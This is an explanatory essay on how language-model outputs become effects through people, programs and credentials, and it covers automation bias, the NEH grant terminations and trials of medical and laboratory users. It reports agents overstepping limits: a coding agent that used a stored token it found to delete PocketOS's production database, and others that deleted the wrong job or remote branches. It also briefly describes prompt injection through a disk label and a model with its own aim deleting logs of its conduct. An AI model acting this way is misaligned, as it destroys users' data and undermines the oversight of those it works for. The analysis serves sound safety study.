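# How a Language Model's Outputs Become Real-World Effects

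## What stands between a model's text and an effect

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and works out which words or symbols should come next. People use such models to answer questions, draft letters, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. In each case, the model's output is text, such as advice, program code or a command formatted for other software to read. This output changes nothing by itself. If a model writes a memo recommending that a ministry cancel a grant, the grant stays in place until an official cancels it. Code that would erase a disk has no effect until a computer runs it.

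An effect is a change outside the model and its conversation, such as a cancelled grant, an erased disk or a new security patch on a hospital's server. A route is the sequence of people, programs and organisations that leads from an output to an effect. Good and bad effects come about through the same routes, since whatever lets a model's text install a patch will often let it remove one too.

A model's output affects the world only through a person, a program or an organisation. The program can be quite simple. *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, an early 2024 explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "scaffolding" software that interprets a model's text as commands and runs them. One of its examples is ChemCrow, which connects a model to chemistry tools and can send instructions to robotic synthesis machines.

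The carrier also needs authority, because a command to move money does nothing if the bank refuses it. An employee gets authority from a job, a supplier from a contract, and a program from a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that gives its holder power over some system. CSET explains that when an action requires a login, either the user completes it or the program has approval in advance, for instance through a stored credential or a browser where the user has already logged in. Some but not all routes also have checks, which are steps that can stop the output from going further, such as a reviewer, a test or a box asking the user to confirm.

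The same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another, because its authority to act is separate from its ability. According to course material from Aalto University, a model may be able to propose an action, but the surrounding program determines which tools exist, what they may do and whether a person has to confirm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the system is. It grades autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operating the system directly to only observing it.

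### One recommendation, four routes

Suppose a model reviews a company's cloud computing bill and writes that the company should delete Volume 7, a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider, because it has had no server attached for 40 days. An unused disk still costs money. The advice is sensible if the disk is unused but terrible if it holds the only copy of last year's accounts, and the model's text is the same in both cases.

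In the simplest case, an engineer reads the model's text before anything happens. If it suggests deleting a disk, she may recognise the disk, ask a colleague or postpone the job. If she goes ahead, she acts under her own login, and the provider's website may slow her down a little. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) describes how this works at Railway, which hosts other companies' software. A customer who deletes a volume through Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to undo it, because the system only schedules the deletion at first.

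The model's output might instead be configuration. Many companies describe their servers and disks in text files, and a program adds or removes equipment to match the files. The model then produces an edited file without the lines for Volume 7. A colleague looks at the edit, usually as a "diff", a display of what has changed. Railway gathers changes to a project into such a diff, and none takes effect until the user deploys them. But deployment can also be automatic. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a setting that starts a deployment, with no further click, when new code is sent to the branch a service tracks. With that kind of setup, the colleague's approval is the last human step, and the deployment program deletes the disk with its own credential.

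An agent can reduce the time between a model's text and its effect to seconds. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, acting, seeing the result and acting again. It writes a tool call, a structured request naming an operation and a target, and the surrounding software executes the request with whatever credential is available. In April 2026, according to founder Jer Crane, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Car rental firms depended on this live database for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

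Nobody had asked for a deletion. By Abdelwahab's account, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and sent a single deletion request. Railway's programming interface ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any script with a valid token. Users could undo a deletion for 48 hours only if it was made from the dashboard. Railway has since extended the undo period to deletions made through the programming interface.

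Finally, the recommendation may go to another company's product, which acts on it automatically under a contract and a permission that someone granted once. The best-documented products of this type don't use a language model to make the recommendation, though they would work just as well with one. In November 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, announced that customers could write rules to continuously clean up storage volumes that aren't attached to a server. According to AWS's documentation page *Recommended actions*, the system recommends deleting a volume after 32 days without a server, and takes a backup copy, called a snapshot, before deleting it. A related service that AWS manages for customers waits only seven days by default and, according to AWS's *Compute Optimizer recommendations supported by Trusted Remediator*, lets customers turn the snapshot off.

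The text about Volume 7 is the same in all these cases, but a person uses judgement at a different point and on a different thing. The engineer judges this disk. Her colleague judges some missing lines in a file, perhaps among two hundred other changes. The agent's user judged a task and may not have known that a deletion was coming. Whoever wrote the cleanup rule judged a whole class of disks, possibly before Volume 7 existed.

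The order by speed is slightly different. The automatic rule waits for weeks, probably longer than the engineer would, but nobody has to look at the disk during that time, and the delay works as a check only if somebody does.

### How bad an effect can get

A deletion can be an afternoon's nuisance or end a business, depending partly on whether someone can restore the earlier state, how completely, and for how long. This reversibility depends much more on the arrangements for recovering the disk than on anything in the model's output. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a feature that restores a deleted volume with its data and settings intact, but only within a retention period set by the customer. The cleanup rules offer a weaker form of undo, which builds a new volume from the snapshot under a different identifier, and AWS warns that this fails if someone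 has deleted the snapshot. Datadog, whose software removes unused cloud resources for its customers, marks as irreversible the deletion of a NAT gateway, a component that lets private servers reach the internet.

Earlier and later accounts differed on whether the PocketOS deletion was reversible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the backups were gone too, along with months of data. Abdelwahab later wrote that the backups had only looked unavailable, that Railway keeps separate copies offsite, and that the customer had recovered all its data. Both accounts may fairly describe what each side could see at the time. But restoring the data could not undo the 30-hour outage that Computing reported, or its effects on PocketOS's customers, some of whom cannot run their businesses without the software.

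A second property is how much damage a single action can do, which engineers call the blast radius. Permissions set its upper limit. A permission is what a credential or setting allows its holder to do, whatever instructions the model has. Railway offers four levels of access: everything in an account, one workspace, one project, or only what a user has expressly granted to an outside application. The token in the PocketOS case had the widest level of access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required. A person had therefore set the limit on possible damage before the agent ran, probably without thinking of it as a decision about AI.

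A company's central administrators can write one automatic AWS rule that applies across many accounts, and the people who run those accounts can read the rule but not edit it. AWS cautions that if the administrators leave the criteria blank, the system applies every recommended action of the selected types.

Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices it. People would notice the loss of a live database within minutes. But a disk that the accounts department attaches once a quarter would count as unused under a 32-day test, and if it were deleted, people might not notice until the quarter ended, long after a 48-hour undo window had closed. The length of an undo window should therefore be judged against how long a loss is likely to go unnoticed.

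The last property is the number of copies acting at once. Many sessions of one model can run at the same moment in unrelated companies. If the model misunderstands what "unused" means, it can make the same mistake wherever there are similar disks, whereas human engineers seldom all make the same error at the same time. The outputs of many copies can also combine to have an effect that no single output would have had. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps, which can worsen an area's traffic by giving each driver the route that looks best for that driver.

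### Why an output may be harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a check on the company's coding agent and lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. These reasons apply nearly as well to a written recommendation.

Honest error is the most ordinary cause. The model may mistake a shared disk for a test disk or pick the wrong target. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Overreach is harder to spot because the model understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. Another agent was asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a body of code) and issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have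 meant only the local ones. Anthropic also counts it as overreach when an agent uses a credential it happened to find, as the PocketOS agent did. By Crane's account, that agent also guessed that the deletion would touch only a test copy, which is an honest error, so one deletion can have both causes.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read, and the model treats them as orders. For example, someone might add a note to a disk's label telling any AI system to recommend deletion. The remaining item on Anthropic's list is a model with an aim of its own, which might recommend deleting the disk that holds logs of its conduct. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior.

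The list leaves out misuse by the user. That is reasonable because the check is meant to compare the agent's action with the user's request, and damage the user asked for would match the request. But a departing employee could ask a model which disks the company would be hurt most by losing, and an honest, accurate answer would be harmful.

How well a check works can depend on what caused the dangerous action. Blocking the action works whatever the cause, as Anthropic points out. An undo window protects well against error and overreach, but an attacker with enough access can delete the snapshots needed to undo the damage, or avoid detection until the window closes.

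### Oracles and tool AI

Well before agents were common, several writers hoped to avoid much of this by building systems that only answer questions. Bostrom, in *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list message of December 2005, argued that a wise asker could use such an "oracle" to make later steps safer, but admitted that an unwise one might ask dangerous questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering, and found that even this raised considerable problems of control. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, proposed "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. As he described them, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise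 some parameter, given a fixed set of data, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the step that follows, so they can choose the summary. He thought the oracles in the literature were agents locked in a box, whereas a tool has no wants and so no reason to deceive anyone. A later essay, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, adds the practical advantage that outside auditors might be able to verify a rule that a system may do nothing except put pixels on a screen.

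Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that if a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves how the protein will fold, so they end up taking the answer on faith. He also denied that software naturally waits for permission. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking, because human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little. A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post had seen the same pattern at work, where a script that answered questions reliably soon got the power to act with as little human input as possible. Branwen later made the economic case at length, arguing that people want a task done more than they want instructions for doing it. If a human overseer accounts for a fraction *f* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make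 the whole at most 1/*f* times faster. An overseer who takes up half the time therefore limits the gain to a doubling, however good the machine becomes. Branwen also expected checking to fade, since people who trust a system verify less of what it tells them (researchers call this automation bias). The critics look right so far about the commercial question, given how many tools for acting developers have since connected to models. Karnofsky's two steps still describe the machinery accurately, since the engineer and the agent in the storage example start from the same calculation and differ only in the second step. But an engineer who deletes Volume 7 solely because the model recommended it has executed action A herself.

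## People who decide on the basis of a model's analysis

The engineer who deletes Volume 7 on a model's advice can look at the disk first. In a larger organisation, the person who decides may never see what the decision is about, or even the model's full answer. For example, one employee might question the model, another might copy its answers into a table, and an official might sign off based on the table. A hiring manager or a military commander could easily be in that official's position.

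The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US government agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In early April 2025 it terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass termination in its history, according to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to help sort the grants. The case is unusually well documented because grantees sued, and the lawsuit brought out emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony of a kind that organisations normally keep private.

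### From a question to a signature

The NEH's usual process for deciding on a proposal is slow. Peer-review panels read the proposal, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities reviews it, and the agency's chair makes the final decision. An NEH official testified that chairs have accepted the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer review. Chairs have therefore always relied mostly on other people's reading. That seems reasonable when several groups of experts have read the proposal, but it means a chair's approval is only about as reliable as the reviews behind it.

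In 2025, DOGE officials directed a review of Biden-era grants for links to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", according to the legal website SDNY Blog. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, began by giving ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and a yes-or-no question. According to the Miami Herald, a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined "DEI" in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

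The short descriptions given to the model left out most of each application and all of the reviewers' opinions. The model was not asked whether the research was good, how much of it was finished, or whether the law allowed anyone to cancel the grant. The question also counted one of the agency's purposes against a grant. Congress authorised the NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American cultural heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, so an accurate "yes" could describe a grant that served a purpose set out in the statute.

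A scholar who saw only a few lines about a book might say that she needed to read the proposal, but a language model will usually answer anyway. ChatGPT also gave rationales for its answers. In a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, McMahon noted the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of these rationales.

The answers went into a spreadsheet along with recommendations from the NEH's own staff. *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes a shared spreadsheet that many people could edit as the central tool of the review. A cell that contains "yes" looks the same whether the answer was obvious or close to a coin toss, and the column doesn't show that nobody defined the term. People can sort and count the entries as if they were all equally reliable, so guesses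 based on short descriptions looked like findings about the grants themselves.

Accounts differ on who made the final decision. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the acting chair, Michael McDonald, cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates. McMahon found that DOGE officials had the decisive say, though no statute gave them that authority. Either way, it is hard to see how the person with legal authority could have examined each grant. At ten minutes each, 1,400 files would take one reader nearly six working weeks. The plaintiffs say that the materially identical termination notices all arrived between 1 and 3 April.

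### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) divides automation bias, or relying too much on a system's advice, into two errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An official makes this error if they cancel a grant because a spreadsheet labels it as DEI, even though they know it has nothing to do with DEI. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. A lawyer could make this error if they ask a model to list the risky clauses in a contract and then read only those.

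*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Such image software is simpler than a language model. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

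On omission errors, Sánchez reports a study in which ten British readers examined images from 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the software missed a cancer, the readers caught a median of 71% of cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they had the software.

Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average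 score was 84.9% in the group with unmodified recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate what a bad recommendation does to someone who reads it. Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Sánchez points out that we can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the training.

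Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes another trial, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors benefited so little from the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The difficulty seems to be telling good advice from bad, and a general instruction to trust the model less would lead doctors to reject some good advice.

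This effect is partly due to advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. But a human expert couldn't advise on as many decisions as a model, which can cover 1,400 grants in an afternoon.

### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

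*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people who work with an unreliable adviser eventually stop listening to it. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before running any analyses. Just over 1,000 people took part: undergraduates in the first three experiments and adults recruited online in the fourth.

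Each participant answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two options and stating a confidence level. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false. In the first four conversations, it established a record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

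| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Fifth question | Adviser always right so far | Half right so far | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One they had right and were sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | One they had right and were sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |
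| 4 | Yes | One they were sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment is the fairest test of feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not. It was also the hardest for the adviser, because on the fifth question the model argued against the correct answer that each participant had given with the most confidence, 95% on average. With feedback, 67% of people whose adviser had always been right gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. People without feedback showed no sign of having learned to distrust an adviser that had misled them four times in a row.

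The 67% is a failure rate, though it is easy to misread as a success. These people had sensibly come to trust a reliable model, then gave up a right answer because of its advice. A model's good record makes its rare errors more persuasive. Suppose, using rates from the fourth experiment, that people accept 90% of the answers from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, and 55% from a model that is wrong half the time. They would accept a wrong answer in 1.8% of cases with the better model and 27.5% with the worse one. The better model is far safer overall, although people are more likely to accept any particular error it makes.

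Trust mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed mistakes, though Jones and colleagues had expected it to build over time. The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all conversations, people agreed with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. They already agreed with the model more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

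People also didn't fully act on their doubts about the adviser. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them ended up with its answer on the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were unsure of that question to begin with. Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. Knowing the subject didn't clearly protect people, but those who scored higher on a measure of willingness to think hard were somewhat more resistant.

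True claims were more persuasive than false ones, but mainly among people who were already confident. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point when the listener was 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points when the listener was 90% sure. People tend to ask a model about things they don't know, and this is where the advantage of true claims is smallest.

Shortening an analysis to a label may remove the signs that help people recognise a false claim. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer. These hints won people over 17% of the time on the last question, against 42% for conversations, but they also left people less able to tell true answers from false ones. In the earlier rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its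 false ones after a conversation, compared with 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones after a hint. This comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating. It suggests that an official who reads only the label has less to go on than the employee who read the model's reasons. The official may also have no view of their own to weigh against the label.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

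Everyone in those experiments had to pick an answer. An official can also decline to decide or send the file back with questions, and AI advice seems to have a particularly strong effect on people's willingness to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and were chosen so that the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could leave an answer blank or say they didn't know.

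In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could choose to consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the shares were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen unasked, as it does in many search engines, and the share was 1%, compared with 35% without AI.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with it. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have dropped or never reached a correct answer that they would have given on their own. Participants with AI were also more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

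A person with no firm view can therefore read a fluent answer and stop feeling unsure well before anyone makes a spreadsheet. If that person then fills in the labels, an "unclear" column might help less than expected, because few people in that position would use it.

### What makes people check

Paying people for accuracy helps a little. Marcoccia and colleagues gave some participants ten cents for a correct answer, took away ten cents for a wrong one, and left the payment unchanged when they declined to answer. When a reminder of these terms appeared with every question, people consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and answered 16% correctly instead of 11%. But people with the same incentives and no AI declined 41% and answered 27% correctly. The sums were tiny, and larger stakes, such as those a doctor or a minister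 faces, might have more effect. Marcoccia and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy.

Feedback had a much larger effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but there it came immediately after each answer and was always correct. A person who takes a model's advice about a career or an investment may wait years for the result, and even then can't be sure that the advice caused it. Some decisions never produce feedback. If a book loses its funding, for example, nobody will find out whether it would have been good.

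Warnings attached to particular answers can partly substitute for feedback. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. Because the traffic light depends on those three models, it would presumably show green for a mistake that they all make.

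*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This may be why software that marks a spot on an image has done better than software that writes a diagnosis. In a large Swedish screening trial in live care, image-marking software helped readers find more cancers. A doctor can look at a marked spot in a moment, whereas Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. His hypothesis fits the results well.

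If it is right, an organisation that wants its signatures to work as checks should make it easy for signers to check the material behind a label. For example, it could put the original file one click away and have signers judge a random sample of cases before seeing the model's output. Sánchez also passes on the professional advice that a clinician should be able to justify accepting a recommendation on some ground other than that the system produced it.

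None of these experiments gives a rate that applies to a ministry or a hospital. The researchers used far more wrong advice than a good model would normally give, because a short session would otherwise have contained too little of it to study. Marcoccia and colleagues found that some newer models answered most of the film questions correctly. Jones and colleagues told their model to argue for false answers and did not pay participants for correct ones, and most of the participants were students at one university. The doctors diagnosed written cases rather than real patients. Real stakes should make people more careful, but real work also brings fatigue, deadlines, and long stretches in which the model is right and checking feels like a waste of time. Someone who approves an agent's actions one by one faces these pressures many times a day.

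### Whether ChatGPT caused the terminations

The experiments start with people who have an answer of their own, or no answer, and measure whether advice changes it. The DOGE employees may have been in a different position, because the review had an aim before anyone typed a prompt. The government told the court that the terminations were meant to carry out presidential directives, eliminate grants associated with DEI and similar subjects, and reduce spending. In the passage the Authors Guild quoted, McMahon wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied rationales to satisfy them.

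The list of cancelled projects also suggests that the labels did little to determine which grants were cancelled. It includes a book on the philosophy of mind, one on a temple theft in 1962 and the antiquities trade, and research on history and memory in Algerian literature. None of these is an obvious example of DEI. Perhaps ChatGPT applied the term very loosely, or a grant could lose its funding without the label. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the court also found that the government had discriminated against grantees for their perceived connections to the Biden administration, which offers some support for the second explanation.

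The model arguably played a larger role. Nobody had defined DEI, so how ChatGPT applied the term determined which grants got the label and, wherever staff followed the label, who lost their money. Without ChatGPT, DOGE would also have needed either weeks of reading or a cruder method, such as a keyword search, which might have produced a quite different list.

ChatGPT's labels made little difference if grants it had cleared were cancelled about as often as grants it had flagged, but they mattered a good deal if most of the cleared grants survived. The spreadsheets could help to settle which happened. On the evidence so far, ChatGPT probably did not cause the decision to make mass cuts, but it may well have affected which grants were cut. It also gave the people making the cuts a written reason for each grant it flagged. A list with a reason beside each entry looks like the result of individual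 review, so colleagues may be slower to object to it.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that they were *ultra vires* (beyond the officials' legal powers) because DOGE had made decisions that Congress had not authorised it to make. That last holding would stand even if all of ChatGPT's labels had been correct. The ruling declared the terminations "without legal effect", as quoted by the plaintiffs in ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

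The court reviewed the decisions based on the model's output thoroughly but slowly. It suspended the terminations in July 2025, almost four months after the notices, and took another nine months to void them. It had to order the government to hand over the shared spreadsheet, which was missing from the records the government first produced. The final order made the government withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

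Some of the effects will outlast the ruling. One plaintiff, Lee Jasperse, lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on NEH money. Another, Elizabeth Kadetsky, says the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university to write her book, and the cancellation came four weeks before her grant was due to start. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August.

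## People who carry out a model's instructions, and machines that replace them

Many effects of a model's output happen only if someone does the work properly. A model may explain correctly how to stop a leak under a sink, but the sink leaks until someone tightens the right joint. That person may forget to tell the model that there are two pipes, misread the reply, follow the worse of two suggestions, or use the wrench badly. Other effects take less skill, as when an official cancels a grant by signing a letter, even if she has misunderstood the analysis behind it.

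What a model knows, how much of it a user manages to extract, and what the user then does correctly can be very different. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually measure only what the model knows. Two large randomised trials also studied how people used models, one with members of the public playing patients and the other with novices in a biology laboratory.

### Patients with a chatbot

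In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a hypothetical medical problem at home. Each participant chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the conditions that fitted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

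The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the conversations to see what the models had told people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions a relevant condition when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Picks the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

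Although the models would have passed many medical exams, people using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, who had a search engine. People using the models chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss came before the model had given any useful advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario meant bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly recommended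 emergency care to the one who added that the headache had started suddenly, but recommended that the other lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of how inconsistent models can be with similar messages. The second user had also left out a fact that a doctor would have asked about, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

Users also failed to use relevant information in the models' replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but at most about half of those users included one in their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed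 pretty confident". The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The level of care probably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the models' own errors play a larger part in getting it wrong. Given the whole scenario, the models chose the right level only 56.3% of the time, so even a user who left nothing out and followed every recommendation would often have gone to the wrong place.

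### Newer models and trained users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old. Newer models do well on similar tasks when tested alone. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 63.6% when they had to answer with one letter from a list and 70.1% when the question was put naturally. In the letter format, models had to choose even if they would normally have asked a question first. The study involved no patients, and its figures can't be compared with the 56.3% because its cases were different from those in the UK trial.

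Stronger models can still fail in emergencies. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In over half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed it immediately.

A model that asked better questions could recover many of the facts that users leave out. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice to patients, suggests that the best reply to a vague symptom may be a few targeted questions and a short safety warning. In its example, weakness on one side of the body would make the case an emergency, while a skipped meal followed by a quick recovery might need only self-care. The paper also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, so a modest improvement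 would reach many people.

Simulated patients were a poor substitute for people when Bean and colleagues tried them, and a developer who relied on them to test such improvements would have missed most of the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Its scores also had no relationship to which scenarios people found hard to diagnose.

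Users who already know some medicine seem to get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the model users got the diagnosis right and nobody in the control group did. Medical students have some idea which details a diagnosis depends on and can recognise a plausible answer. That may explain much of the difference from the UK trial, though the cases differed too.

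### Novices in a laboratory

The participants in the medical trial only had to make a choice. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, much of which is tacit knowledge that people learn by doing rather than by reading.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks, with no technical help from staff. The researchers chose skills that are used in legitimate research but could also be misused, so the result bears on the biological risk thresholds that AI companies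 set for their models.

The main measure was whether a person completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did.

With only nine successes in total, chance could have hidden quite a large effect, so the models may still have made a difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would have about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

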